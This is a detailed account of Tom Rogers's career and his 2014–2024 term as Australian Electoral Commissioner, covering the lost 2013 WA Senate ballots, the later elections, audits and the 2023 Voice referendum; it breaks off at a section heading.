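# Tom Rogers: from Army officer to Australian Electoral Commissioner, 2014–2024

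## From the Army to Electoral Commissioner, 1983–2014

Tom Rogers is a former Australian Army officer who headed the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), the independent federal agency that keeps the electoral roll and runs federal elections and referendums. He took over after the agency lost 1,370 ballot papers, which led a court to void a Senate election. He ran the federal elections of 2016, 2019 and 2022 and the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. In 2024 he told a Senate inquiry that the AEC could not deal with AI-generated falsehoods about voting.

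Rogers's term as Electoral Commissioner, the chief executive of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), ran from 15 December 2014 to 14 December 2024. Nobody has held the post for longer since the AEC began in 1984, though its list *The Commonwealth's most senior electoral officers since 1901* includes earlier officials who served longer, such as Victor Turner (1934 to 1954). The Department of Finance's *Appointment acting Australian Electoral Commissioner* (2024) describes Rogers's time as an "11-year term". His formal appointment lasted ten years, and the total is close to eleven only if it includes the ten months he spent acting in the job in 2014.

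### The office and its powers

The commission itself has three members: a part-time chairperson, who is a serving or retired judge; the full-time Electoral Commissioner; and a part-time non-judicial member. By convention, the Australian Statistician fills the last position, the responsible minister told senators at a November 2014 hearing (Parliament of Australia website). The agency below them, the AEC, had nearly 850 ongoing staff in mid-2013, and needed some 80,000 temporary workers and more than 9,100 polling places for that year's election, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

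The government chooses the Commissioner, and the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, makes the appointment for a fixed term. A Commissioner who quits submits their resignation to the Governor-General, as the AEC noted in the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2014). The Special Minister of State answers for the AEC in parliament but has little room to interfere in an election, because the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918 prescribes in great detail how elections work. This protection is limited, since ministers still decide who gets the job and whether to renew the term.

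Senators question the Commissioner several times a year at Senate estimates, their hearings on agencies' spending and conduct. The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, drawn from both houses, reviews each federal election. The ANAO audits the agency, and the High Court, sitting as the Court of Disputed Returns, can void a result. In early 2014 the AEC was answering to all four.

The AEC has much less power over what people tell voters than its name might suggest. Section 321D of the Act requires anyone who pays for an advertisement meant to influence votes, or prints a leaflet or how-to-vote card, to attach an authorisation, which states who is responsible for it. The same rule applies to anyone communicating such material for a party, candidate or other body that has to disclose its finances. The purpose, according to the AEC's *Authorising electoral communications*, is to let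 voters know where a message comes from. The Act does not regulate whether the message is true, so a false advertisement with a proper authorisation is lawful under this section.

Section 329 does concern content, but only narrowly. Between the issue of the election writs and the close of polling, it is a crime to publish anything likely to mislead a voter "in relation to the casting of a vote". Since a High Court decision in 1981, judges have taken that phrase to mean the process of voting, not the political judgement behind the vote. The section therefore doesn't cover a lie about a rival's tax policy, but the AEC considers it an offence for a candidate's card to show a single tick in a House of Representatives contest, where voters must number every box.

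The Australian Electoral Commission's *FAQ* on misleading advertisements describes a borderline case. On polling day, someone put up signs beside real AEC signs, in a purple and white close to the AEC's own colours. The text, in Mandarin, told people that the "correct" way to vote was to put one party first. The Federal Court held in 2019 that the signs were misleading. The judges asked whether there was a real chance of deceiving any elector, even a gullible one. That is a generous test when a message is about the mechanics of voting. An individual could face three years in prison, a fine of up to $27,500 at 2023 rates, or both. A person who could not reasonably have known that the material was misleading has a defence. The AEC can ask the publisher to stop, seek an injunction, or refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Referendums have an equivalent offence.

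### Soldier, project manager, police educator

In 1983, Rogers graduated from the Royal Military College, Duntroon, the Army's officer school in Canberra. According to the ANU National Security College's *Tom Rogers AO*, he then served at the Australian Defence Force Academy, was senior instructor in leadership at Duntroon, and commanded Observer Group Golan–Tiberias, a United Nations observer mission on the Golan Heights. He left the Army in 2000.

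Dennett (2015) called Rogers a 20-year veteran in *The fall and rise of AEC*, a profile for the public-service news site The Mandarin. Rogers left about 17 years after graduating. His time as a cadet might account for the difference, but the published career summaries give no date for his entry, so 17 years after graduation is the more reliable figure.

He joined Raytheon Australia, the local arm of the American defence contractor, as a senior project manager. There he led the team that delivered what the college calls the Sydney Olympics' "major preparedness and readiness activity". This work must have come within months of his leaving the Army, since the Games opened in September 2000.

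Rogers was executive director of the Australian Institute of Police Management, which the Australian Federal Police administers and which trains senior police and emergency-service managers. The ANU college places this job "prior to his time at the AEC", but he worked at the AEC twice. The profile at International IDEA's *Tom Rogers* (an intergovernmental body that supports democracy) has nearly the same text, so it adds little independent evidence. Business News' *Tom Rogers* dates his first period at the AEC, as Australian Electoral Officer for New South Wales, from March 2007 to June 2009, and has him rejoining as Deputy Electoral Commissioner in January 2012. Warwick Jones, the institute's next known head, began acting in the post in December 2011, a month before Rogers returned to the AEC, according to ANZSEBP's *Warwick Jones*, a page from a society for evidence-based policing. Rogers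 therefore probably ran the institute between his two electoral jobs, but this is an inference because none of these pages gives his dates there.

As Australian Electoral Officer for New South Wales, Rogers managed the AEC's work in the state and was the returning officer for its Senate election. He held the post through the 2007 federal election, so he knew the job from experience when his counterpart in Western Australia lost some ballot papers in 2013.

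### How the AEC lost 1,370 votes

On 7 September 2013 Western Australians elected six senators from 62 candidates. A voter could put a single "1" above a line on the ballot paper to adopt a party's ticket, its preset order of preferences. To win, a candidate needed one-seventh of the valid votes, plus one. When no remaining candidate had reached that quota, officials excluded the one with the fewest votes and passed those votes to the next preference, repeating this until six candidates had won. Because party tickets moved votes in large blocks, the order in which minor candidates were excluded could decide who got the final seats.

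The last two seats depended on the 50th exclusion, when Murray Bow of the Shooters and Fishers had 23,515 votes and Jamie van Burgel of the Australian Christians had 23,501. Neither man won a seat on any count. Excluding van Burgel gave the seats to Zhenya Wang of the Palmer United Party and Labor's Louise Pratt, while excluding Bow gave them to Wayne Dropulich of the Australian Sports Party and Scott Ludlam of the Greens.

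The state's electoral officer, Peter Kramer, announced Wang and Pratt as winners on 2 October. Dropulich and Ludlam asked for a recount, and Kramer refused the next day because they had identified no specific problem with the count. They appealed to the Electoral Commissioner, Ed Killesteyn, who on 10 October ordered a recount of the above-the-line papers and the obviously informal (invalid) ones. Together these were about 96 per cent of the votes.

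The recount began on 17 October in a former shop in Northbridge, Perth. The AEC later had Mick Keelty, a former head of the Australian Federal Police, investigate what happened there. According to Keelty (2013), in *Inquiry into the 2013 WA Senate Election*, staff realised on 22 October that they could not find 1,139 ballot papers from the Division of Pearce, roughly three boxes. On 25 October they found that a box of 231 was also missing from the Division of Forrest. They had already mislaid and found boxes twice during the recount, so they expected the missing papers to turn up.

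Rogers told Dennett that when the state manager broke the news to head office by video call, "it's like the room elongated". When it became clear that the missing votes were not on a stray pallet, he flew out within hours. Seven minutes after reaching the recount centre, he told Killesteyn that there was a major problem and that, like a plane crash, it involved more than a single fault. This account comes from a friendly profile published sixteen months later and seems to rest largely on Rogers's own telling. Keelty's report confirms that the AEC sent its Deputy Commissioner to support the Perth office, but does not mention the seven minutes.

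On 31 October the AEC's operations director in Perth emailed the candidates. In the email, *WA Senate Recount*, O'Shaughnessy (2013) apologised, put the number of missing votes at 1,375 (the AEC later settled on 1,370) and announced Keelty's appointment. Staff finished the recount without the missing papers. This time Dropulich and Ludlam won, and Kramer declared them elected on 4 November. On 15 November the AEC petitioned the court to void the election.

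Keelty never found out where the papers went. Someone might have taken them, couriers might have lost them, or staff might have packed them in the wrong boxes or thrown them out with the recycling. He did not rule out a crime, but nothing he saw made one more likely than simple loss. He described a system in which any of this could happen unnoticed. One worker at the Northbridge loading dock realised that nobody was in charge of receiving pallets and took on the job himself. The warehouse had no cameras or alarms, and its roller door stood open for long periods to let in cool air. At the recount centre, ballots lay overnight in open boxes with one security guard. Pearce staff had labelled reused boxes in felt pen and sent them to the warehouse in three separate loads. The AEC never took up the transport contractor's offer of a free tracking system.

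Keelty thought the sloppiness reflected an attitude among staff, who saw Senate papers as less important than House papers and as "dead" once the second count was over. He recommended that the AEC treat every ballot as live until it is lawfully destroyed. He also said that the loss would probably have gone unnoticed without the recount. The last full Senate recount had been about thirty years earlier, so nobody can say how many boxes went missing in the elections between.

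Keelty's findings concerned one state, but the ANAO's 2014 follow-up audit suggests that the problems extended beyond the Perth office. A security risk assessment had raised ballot transport and storage before the 2007 election. In April 2010 the auditors recommended that the AEC look at options for better physical security. A few months later, a box of Western Australian Senate papers fell off an open utility truck and ended up on a railway line in Perth. The AEC responded mostly by reminding polling staff to keep papers secure. In March 2012, about two months after Rogers became deputy, officials told the agency's audit committee that they had dealt with every recommendation.

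### Twelve votes, fourteen votes, one vote

The lost papers were about one in a thousand of the 1,349,635 that voters had submitted, but even that many could void the election because the gap between Bow and van Burgel was so small. The High Court of Australia's *Australian Electoral Commission v Johnston* (2014) gives the figures at the 50th exclusion.

| Count | Bow | Van Burgel | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
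| Second count, all papers | 23,515 | 23,501 | Bow by 14 |
| Recount, without the lost papers | 23,514 | 23,526 | Van Burgel by 12 |
| Recount plus earlier records of the lost papers | 23,532 | 23,531 | Bow by 1 |

The declared result therefore depended on a margin of 12 votes, and more than a hundred times that many papers were missing. On the AEC's own calculation, shown in the last row, Wang and Pratt would have won back their Senate places by one vote.

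Wang, along with a voter named Simon Mead, wanted the court to do just that. Justice Kenneth Hayne refused on 18 February 2014. Under section 365 of the Act, when an official's error prevents people from voting, the court may not consider evidence of how they meant to vote in deciding whether the error changed the result. Wang's side argued that these people had voted because they had put their papers in the box. Hayne thought voting also included having the paper counted, because the Constitution requires senators "directly chosen by the people" and a paper left out of the deciding count plays no part in that choice. Official error had therefore prevented 1,370 people from voting, and the old tallies of their papers were inadmissible.

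He also rejected combining figures from two counts to produce a result. A recount starts afresh, and party scrutineers have the right to dispute any paper in it, but they could not dispute papers that had been lost. Officials in the recount had moved 3,913 papers to different piles from those in the earlier count. With a margin of one vote, a single such change among the lost papers could have changed the result.

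Dropulich, by contrast, argued that if the court could not look at the records, either outcome was equally probable, so no one could call the result "likely" to be affected. Hayne answered that this would require a petitioner to prove the true result, when the closeness of the count and the shifting tallies were already enough. On 20 February he voided the election for all six seats.

Western Australians voted again on 5 April. Keelty had estimated that a fresh election would cost $13 million, compared with perhaps $30 for a box of ballot papers. The ANAO estimated the additional cost at $23.2 million. The political outcome differed from both of the 2013 counts.

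### Ten months as acting commissioner

Killesteyn and Kramer both resigned on Friday 21 February 2014, the day after the order. Killesteyn had only just begun a second five-year term, which the previous government had announced in April 2013 (Dreyfus, *Appointment of the Electoral Commissioner*, 2013). The New Daily's *Electoral bosses quit WA debacle* (2014) reported that he would stay on leave until his resignation took effect on 4 July; the AEC later gave the date as 27 June. The Special Minister of State, Michael Ronaldson, said the AEC "must regain the confidence of the community" (Bombala Times, *Electoral commissioner Ed Killesteyn resigns after bungled WA Senate vote*). Rogers, as deputy, would act as commissioner in the meantime.

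His first job was the rerun, six weeks away, which had its own problem with ballot security. On 31 March, a mobile team taking votes at an aged-care home found a fault in its ballot box and improvised a container that turned out not to be fully secure. The AEC took legal advice, treated those residents as not having voted, and arranged for them to vote again. It announced the problem on 3 April, two days before polling day.

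Rogers spent much of the rest of the year appearing before inquiries. When senators asked how he was holding up, he answered "Annus horribilis". According to Dennett, he said that the AEC had "stuffed up" through its own complacency and that neither the government nor parliament was to blame. He accepted the findings of each report as it came out. His candour was politically sensible for an acting head who wanted money and support for reform, but the evidence also supported what he said.

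On 13 November Rogers determined how many House seats each state would have at the next election, giving Western Australia one more, for a total of 16. He was still Acting Electoral Commissioner when he announced the start of the boundary changes that December, according to Everything Geraldton's *Commencement of the redistribution of federal electoral boundaries in Western Australia* (2014).

The government appointed Rogers Electoral Commissioner on 15 December 2014 for a five-year term. According to the staffing table in the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2015), the agency he had to reform had an acting deputy commissioner in late February 2015 and still had no permanent electoral officer for Western Australia. The commission's non-judicial seat was also empty, leaving only Rogers and a chairperson whose term had a month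 to run.

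## Rebuilding the commission and running three federal elections, 2015–2022

Rogers had at most two years to prepare for the next federal election, which the Prime Minister could call early. In February 2015 Dennett reported that Rogers was treating Keelty's recommendations as a minimum and had started with ballot security and training.

### New rules, old audits

By 2016 the AEC had procedures for handling ballot papers at every stage, from printing to lawful destruction. Staff and scrutineers wore identification, and senior temporary workers went through character checks. The AEC rewrote its training, tightened its transport contracts and changed how it dealt with rubbish at polling and counting centres. The lost votes may have been thrown out with such rubbish. The AEC also published a service plan with targets for the election. The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters' *Report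 on the conduct of the 2016 federal election* (2018) describes these changes.

In the 2014 rerun in Western Australia, some polling places did not follow the new rules. Three weeks beforehand, Rogers told the committee that every polling place would have a ballot box guard, but seven of the polling places that AEC teams inspected had none on their staffing list. *AEC audit* (Dennett, 2014) reports that 49 of 203 polling places also fell short of the requirements for a secure ballot zone. The AEC had allocated its staff before Rogers gave his assurance, so he could have checked whether it was correct.

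In November 2014 the ANAO, following up recommendations it had made in 2010, reported that the AEC had no record of a suitability check for the people in 34 per cent of polling roles at the 2013 election. At 1,141 polling places, which took more than 1.2 million votes, the AEC could not show that the officer in charge had finished the home training. The AEC had also recorded a recommendation on workforce planning as complete without writing the plan.

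The ANAO's *Third Follow-up Audit* covered seven more items. The AEC had fully carried out one, partly carried out five, and failed to carry out the other, which was to widen the doorknock survey it used to check the electoral roll. It had instead narrowed the survey to the cheapest places to visit. In 2014 the AEC had told the parliamentary committee that all the recommendations were complete.

The AEC replied that it had cut the number of eligible people missing from the roll from 1.5 million to 1.2 million. It accepted a new recommendation to publish enrolment targets and agreed, with qualifications, to find a better way to measure the roll's accuracy. Much of what the auditors criticised happened before Rogers took charge, although he was deputy for part of that time. The auditors saw the AEC as more willing to learn in its response to Keelty than it had been before, but they did not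 expect the full reforms to be in place until the election after next.

Rogers repeatedly said in public that the AEC was at fault, hoping to stop his staff from looking for someone else to blame. In The National Security Podcast's *Democratic resilience in the digital age* (2025), he described the approach as "owning it, never shying away from mistakes". The mistakes of 2013 happened under his predecessor, but Rogers was in charge of the 2016 election.

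### 2016: a new Senate count in fifteen weeks

On 18 March 2016, parliament abolished the party tickets that had made the 2013 Western Australian count so unpredictable. Voters now had to number at least six parties above the line or at least twelve candidates below it. Savings provisions allowed a ballot paper with fewer numbers, even a single "1" above the line, to count if the voter's intention was clear. About 908,000 voters needed these provisions, but 86.8 per cent numbered six or more boxes above the line, so most people had understood the change.

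Polling day was 2 July. The roll held 15.7 million people, 95 per cent of those eligible, up from 92.4 per cent in 2013, largely because the AEC could now enrol people using data from other agencies. Turnout for the House of Representatives fell to 91 per cent of enrolled voters, the lowest since voting became compulsory in the 1920s. This fall came after the AEC had added many people who had not enrolled themselves, and the share of all eligible people who voted rose slightly, from about 86.1 to 86.5 per cent.

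Temporary staff had a harder time. Their union told the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters that the AEC had issued 14 sets of procedures, each more than 25 pages, and was still changing the ballot paper rules the day before polling. Many workers never read the final version. The AEC said it could not afford the deeper changes to recruitment and staff management that its critics wanted.

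The AEC's biggest problem was the Senate count. Under the old system, 97 per cent of ballot papers were marked for a party ticket, which staff could enter easily. Now staff had to record every number on 14.4 million papers, a total of over 101 million preferences. The AEC hired Fuji Xerox Businessforce to build a scanning system, at a cost of $27.2 million.

Software read each scanned paper, and human operators checked anything it could not read with confidence. Under the original design, a person would also have typed in the preferences on only one paper in 50, as a quality check. In early June, when the system was passing only 59 per cent of its acceptance tests, Rogers ordered that a human view every paper. After that, an operator who could not see the software's reading typed in each paper's preferences, and AEC staff resolved any mismatch. The ANAO put the extra direct cost at $6.6 million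 to $8.6 million. The precaution was sensible given the test results, but the AEC did not count the mismatches, so the number of errors caught is unknown.

In its January 2018 audit, the ANAO concluded that the AEC had not shown value for money. The AEC had used an existing agreement with the supplier without open competition, and nothing in its records showed that it had considered cost when deciding to adopt scanning. The security findings were more serious. The AEC had not met 107 of the 426 government security controls it considered relevant, and 61 of those gaps probably carried a high risk. Two days before the election, an accredited outside assessor reported that the system had not passed the first of two assessment stages. The AEC gave the system provisional accreditation on 6 July, after scanning had begun.

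Rogers did not get all the facts. Staff briefed him that the system complied with the government's security manual. His deputy corrected this in a note on 22 June, but mentioned only two risks and said that the team had dealt with all eight recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, which had in fact made 19. The AEC then told the public in its annual report that a specialist agency had accredited the system under a programme whose first stage the system had failed. That statement is inconsistent with a policy of owning mistakes, regardless of who wrote it.

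None of this means the count was wrong. The auditors accepted that the AEC's monitoring was good enough to rule out large-scale tampering. AEC inspectors compared 1,510 paper ballots with the electronic record and found and corrected four processing errors. A random sample of that size can give a fair estimate of the national error rate, but it is little help in judging a close contest for the last seat in one state. The inspectors also checked only the first six preferences. The AEC published the preference data so that anyone could repeat the calculation, but outsiders could not check the data against the paper ballots.

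Some party scrutineers told the committee that ballots stayed on screen for as little as two seconds and that nobody could call them back. The committee found no evidence of a compromised result but recommended that an independent expert at each scanning centre make random checks against the paper ballots. A Melbourne University professor quoted in SBS's *Damning report finds AEC bungled security in 2016 election, costing millions* (2018) complained that the AEC was "not really producing evidence" for its announced outcome. That criticism is fair even if every senator was rightly elected.

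The auditors also looked at whether the AEC could now keep track of its ballot papers, the original purpose of the reforms. The AEC had reported that it accounted for 100 per cent of them. It based this on an email that asked state managers, four months after polling day, whether they knew of any missing papers. At 1,312 of 8,199 polling locations, the numbers of House and Senate papers differed by more than the AEC's own limit. Clerical mistakes can cause such differences, and the ANAO did not conclude that anyone had lost a vote, but the AEC could not prove that it had accounted for every paper.

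Rogers answered this audit much more combatively than the earlier ones. He accused the auditors of overlooking the pressures on the project team, according to iTnews' *AEC cops flak for senate vote count system*, and told SBS that he was "highly confident" in the data and "incredibly proud" of the system. In its formal reply, the AEC stressed that it had only three months and that a failed count would have been catastrophic. Those pressures excuse much of the haste, but not the inaccurate public statements. The AEC agreed to improve security, and agreed with qualifications to open tendering and to verifying the data at future elections. Less than three months after the audit came out, it gave the same supplier a new $27 million contract, according to ARN's *Fuji Xerox handed fresh $27m govt ballot scanning deal*.

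### Thirty-seven votes in Herbert

Labor's Cathy O'Toole beat the sitting government member, Ewen Jones, by 37 votes in Herbert, a Queensland seat centred on Townsville. The result left Malcolm Turnbull's government with a majority of one, according to SBS's *Labor wins Herbert by 37 votes, says Australian Electoral Commission*.

Polling staff mark off each voter's name on a copy of the roll. The AEC later compares the copies to find names with more than one mark. An extra mark could mean somebody voted twice or an official marked the wrong name. The AEC's internal email *Multi-voters Herbert* records that no law specified how to handle such cases, so the AEC reviewed them jointly with the federal police.

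On 27 July 2016 the AEC referred 42 cases to the police and warned that they might have affected the result. Fifteen officers went to Townsville the next day, and within a week the police had contacted all 42 people. The Australian Federal Police's *Question No. BE17-040* (2017) attributes 33 cases to possible polling-place anomalies and five to possible confusion because of illness or language. The police found no obvious explanation for the other four, and not enough evidence to identify any offence.

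The dispute came back in February 2024, when Queensland senator Gerard Rennick told Rogers at Senate estimates that Herbert had 50 multiple votes and that Jones had lost by only 37. In *The AEC must ensure fair elections*, Rennick (2024) presented this as a case where multiple voting could have changed the outcome. Senator Ian Macdonald had spoken of about 200 cases in 2017. In *Question No. BE17-041* (2017), the Australian Federal Police confirmed only the 42 referrals and left the AEC to explain the 200. The counts of 42, 50 and 200 may come from different stages of the AEC's checks.

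If all 42 people did vote twice, each added one extra vote to the count. Removing an extra vote for O'Toole would cut her lead by one, while removing one for Jones would increase it by one. To reverse the result, at least 40 of the 42 extra votes would have to have gone to O'Toole. With Rennick's figure of 50, the minimum is 44. With Macdonald's 200, it is 119, or about 60 per cent, which is quite possible. Whether Macdonald's 200 marks were real votes therefore matters much more than whether 50 is larger than 37.

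Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check how these people voted. Courts have sometimes ruled against the winner because of that uncertainty. In a 1904 case that the Federal Court later reviewed, the High Court voided an election because 91 ineligible people had voted, enough to change the result if they had all voted the same way. Rennick's comparison therefore has some legal basis, but a court would need evidence that extra votes were cast, and a double mark on a list is only a reason to look for that evidence. If the nine cases that the police did not attribute to polling-place anomalies were all extra votes for O'Toole, she would still have won by 28 votes without them. However, the police said only that the other 33 were "potentially" anomalies, which is not proof.

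Rogers told Rennick that multiple voting was "vanishingly small" and that the AEC would go to court itself if multiple votes ever put a result in doubt. He also agreed to report the figures by electorate. Rennick's better argument was that figures in an annual report come too late for a losing candidate, who has 40 days after the return of the writs to challenge a result. Rogers promised to work as quickly as possible but did not commit to meeting the 40-day deadline.

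Jones's party might have had a better case over people who could not vote. The Poll Bludger's *Late count* (2016) mentioned complaints about soldiers on exercise in South Australia, perhaps 85 of them from Townsville, and about a hospital ward that AEC staff had allegedly missed. If official error had kept 37 or more people from voting, the court could not have asked how they meant to vote, just as it could not in Western Australia. The party decided not to petition.

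### 2019: posters in the AEC's colours

About 16.4 million people were on the roll for the election of 18 May 2019, and House turnout recovered to just under 92 per cent. The AEC planned to use twice as many electronic rolls as in 2016, which would help staff catch people trying to vote twice. The main controversy was over the Chinese-language signs at polling places in two Melbourne seats, Chisholm and Kooyong, which led to the Federal Court's ruling on section 329.

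Simon Frost, the Liberal Party's acting state director in Victoria, authorised the posters and meant them to look like AEC signs. Campaign workers put them next to real AEC signs at at least 16 polling places in Chisholm and 11 in Kooyong. When a reporter asked Gladys Liu, the Liberal candidate in Chisholm, about the resemblance, she called the poster "a good sign to have to inform people how to vote".

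Apart from some action at individual polling places, the AEC did not try to have the party's signs removed that day, even though they copied its own. It believed the signs urged people to choose a party, while section 329 covers only the act of voting. It took the same position in court when a Chisholm voter and a defeated Kooyong candidate challenged the results. In *Garbett v Liu* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia rejected this view as too narrow. The judges found that Frost had breached the section, because a voter who took the poster for an official sign would read that only a Liberal vote was valid, which is a false statement about how to vote.

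The judges nevertheless let both results stand. The test was whether there was a real chance that the signs had changed who won. Liu's margin was 1,090 votes, so the signs would have had to move at least 546 votes to her from her closest rival. In Kooyong, which Josh Frydenberg won by 11,287 votes, the number was 5,644. The judges thought very few people would feel obliged to follow such an instruction. They also found that neither candidate had authorised the signs. They left open whether a fake AEC sign would be illegal if it merely encouraged people to vote Liberal without misstating the rules.

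On 24 December 2019, nine days after Rogers began a second five-year term, the Finance Minister, Cormann, credited him with "two smooth-running Federal Elections" in *Reappointment of Australian Electoral Commissioner*. The elections probably did run smoothly for most voters, but the description is generous for the 2016 Senate count.

### 2022: voting with COVID-19

The AEC first held a federal vote under pandemic conditions in July 2020, at the Eden-Monaro by-election in New South Wales. It included its plan for the by-election and a list of its other COVID-19 measures in a submission to parliament on elections during emergencies. The general election of 21 May 2022 was far larger, with about 17.2 million people on the roll. Rogers has since put the election workforce at 105,000. In the last week of the campaign, so many temporary staff were ill that the AEC warned some regional polling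 places might not open.

Parliament had also allowed people isolating with COVID-19 to vote by telephone, using a system much like the one for blind voters. A caller registered, received a code, and then rang again to give their preferences to an official who did not know their name. At first, telephone voting was open only to people who tested positive after 6 pm on the Tuesday before polling day. Anyone who had tested positive earlier was supposed to apply for a postal vote by Wednesday evening.

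By Thursday it was obvious that people who had fallen ill over the previous weekend and missed the postal deadline could neither leave home nor vote by phone, even though voting was compulsory. On Friday 20 May, the day before the election, the government followed the AEC's recommendation and extended phone voting to anyone who had tested positive since 6 pm on 13 May. This closed the gap, but the AEC and the government could have foreseen the problem when they set the two deadlines. House turnout was just under 90 per cent, the lowest since voting became compulsory. The pandemic may have contributed, but turnout had also fallen in 2016, so it is hard to say by how much.

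### Answering false claims about voting

Rogers told The National Security Podcast that when he became deputy in 2012, most electoral agencies thought it was enough to run a good election. During his time in charge, the AEC also began to respond to false claims about how elections work. It stayed out of arguments about parties and policies, which Rogers called "the contest of ideas". This matched its legal powers and kept the AEC from having to judge politicians' honesty.

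The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, formed in 2018, brings the AEC together with police, intelligence and other federal agencies to share information about threats such as foreign interference and to advise the Electoral Commissioner. The taskforce does not run elections or rule on whether political claims are true.

For the 2019 election, the AEC launched "Stop and Consider", an advertising campaign that asked voters to check who had published a message, when, and whether it might be a scam. In 2022 it added a disinformation register, a public list of prominent false claims about the voting process, each with the AEC's correction. Such a register gives journalists and voters a correction they can cite, but it can also expose people to false claims they would never have seen.

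These were based on what Rogers calls the reputation management system, an internal scheme for looking after the AEC's public standing. After a few months he noticed that the first version left out running elections well, which he had taken for granted, and he added it. In his view, an agency has to both be competent and explain itself.

The podcast's host introduced the AEC as one of the most trusted parts of the public service, and Rogers attributed this mainly to openness. He also said that Australians had looked at elections overseas and preferred their own, which makes it hard to credit the campaign or the register for that trust. High trust in a survey would not show that either tool worked, since most people had voted without trouble for years before either existed. A useful test would ask people who saw the AEC's corrections, and similar people who did not, what they believed about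 the voting rules.

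## The 2023 Voice referendum and the dispute over ticks and crosses

On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to create an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice by adding a chapter to the Constitution. The Voice could have made representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Parliament would have decided who sat on it and how it worked. The ballot paper described the proposed law, asked "Do you approve this proposed alteration?" and gave voters one box for the answer.

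To pass, a referendum needs a double majority, which means more than half of the formal votes nationally and more than half in at least four of the six states. Votes in the territories count only towards the national total. Before 2023, voters had approved eight of 44 proposals and rejected the two most recent, in 1999.

### A first referendum for half the roll

Rogers called the referendum "statistically, Australia's largest ever electoral event" in his introduction to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Report 2023* (2024). About 47 per cent of people on the roll had never voted in a referendum. The commission's research found that some people thought voting was optional, that they had to enrol separately, or that the result would not bind anyone.

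The AEC found it harder to recruit staff for the referendum than for an election. Polling workers had to be neutral on the Voice as well as politically neutral, and many community groups that might have helped with recruitment had already taken a side. The AEC suspended its contracts with any Indigenous partner organisation that had declared for Yes or No, which kept its staff impartial but probably lost it some useful local contacts. It eventually filled 99,133 temporary positions with 84,781 people.

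The roll had grown from about 12.4 million people in 1999 to 17,676,347 by the time it closed. The AEC estimated that this was 97.7 per cent of those eligible, the highest rate for any federal vote. The estimated enrolment rate among Indigenous Australians rose much more, from 74.7 per cent in June 2017 to 81.7 per cent in June 2022 and 94.1 per cent in June 2023.

Parliament had been pressing the AEC about Indigenous voters, especially in remote areas. In February 2023 the electoral matters committee backed the government's bill to update referendum law on condition that it did more for Indigenous participation, according to the House of Representatives' *Review supports passage of Referendum legislation* (2023). In June it asked the government to fund direct work between the AEC and Indigenous community organisations, a recommendation reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Committee Recommends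 Significant Changes to Federal Electoral System* (2023).

By then the AEC had found one cause of the problem. It acknowledged that enrolling people from other agencies' records, after sending them a notice, had initially worked less well in remote areas. In September 2022 it brought in new data from Centrelink, the welfare payments agency, and added 14,000 Indigenous people to the roll. It then ran two trials in 60 remote communities. Posting notices to people who get their mail in a shared community bag added 550, and emailing notices added another 800. The AEC then applied the new rules nationally and added 45,000 more Indigenous people in June 2023. Since changing its procedures enrolled so many people so quickly, its earlier procedures must have caused a good part of the gap.

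Getting people onto the roll did not guarantee they would vote. The AEC sent mobile teams by four-wheel drive, helicopter, light plane and ferry, and offered voting in 68 per cent more remote localities than in 2022. In six electorates it also tested a way to find Indigenous voters on the roll under other names they used, which helped 5,016 people. Turnout in the Northern Territory was still 71.5 per cent, far below that of every state. That figure covers all Territorians, so it doesn't measure Indigenous turnout, but it suggests that the enrolment rate overstates how many people took part.

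### False claims and threats

People were accusing the government of rigging the referendum before the dispute over ticks began. *No basis to claims Voice referendum will be rigged*, Jeffery's fact check of 16 August 2023, described months of such posts on Facebook. In June the same fact-checkers had addressed a false story that American voting machines would change the result.

The AEC tried to "flood the zone" with accurate information about voting. Its spokespeople gave more than 400 interviews between the issue and the return of the writ, and its disinformation register listed 14 false claims about the referendum, including the old claim that staff supply pencils so they can rub out votes. It also dropped most of the humour it had used on social media in 2022, because it thought the mood had become too hostile.

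Some of that hostility reached the staff. People filmed and harassed them at polling places and counting centres, and tried to identify some of them online. Federal police officers worked inside the AEC to monitor demonstrations, and offices received special safes for opening suspicious mail. By 8 November the AEC had recorded 288 security incidents. It classed 55 as threats to its personnel and another 55 as threats people made to others or themselves. The largest category, with 72 incidents, was "threat to process", which included asking to see the writ and campaigning too close to a polling place. The total is therefore a poor measure of physical danger, although the threats to staff were serious.

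### The Sky News interview

In late August a Sky News interviewer asked Rogers how broadly the AEC would interpret a ballot paper marked with a tick, a cross or a number 1. He told voters to write yes or no in English. He added that officials would probably accept a tick as a Yes vote but would not accept a cross.

Begg (2023), in *Ticked off about crosses*, dates the interview to 23 August, while AAP FactCheck dates it to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Cross (2023), in *AEC responds to 'tick' and 'cross' referendum voting outrage*, reports that a host on the Sydney radio station 2GB called the remarks "dodgy" on Thursday 24 August, before the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, complained on air. An interview early that morning would also fit.

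Rogers was describing the savings provisions in the Referendum (Machinery Provisions) Act 1984. The Act directs voters to write "Yes" or "No", but a vote still counts if the voter's intention is clear, as with Senate papers. AEC guidance applied that test as follows.

| Mark in the box | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | Formal | The method set out in the Act |
| "Y" or "N" | Formal | The Act presumes that the voter means yes or no |
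| A word such as "definitely" or "never" | Formal | Same meaning as yes or no |
| Tick | Formal, counted as Yes | A tick shows approval |
| Cross | Informal | A cross could mean yes or no |
| "Not sure", or a blank box | Informal | No clear answer |

The rule predated the Voice referendum. Government lawyers had given the AEC the same advice since at least 1988. The polling analyst Kevin Bonham told AAP FactCheck that parliament knew of the AEC's interpretation in 1989 and considered changing the law, but did not. In 1999 a Federal Court judge refused to order that papers with unusual marks be set aside, and commented that it was hard to see what a tick could mean other than approval.

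However, the precedents were less exact than the AEC implied. The guidance rejected a cross only on a ballot with a single question, presumably because, when there are several questions, a voter's other answers can show what a cross means. The 1988 referendum had four questions and the 1999 referendum had two. According to the AEC's list of past votes, the last referendum with one question was in 1951, and the advice, though old, had never applied to a federal referendum with only one question.

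### The complaint from Dutton and Cash

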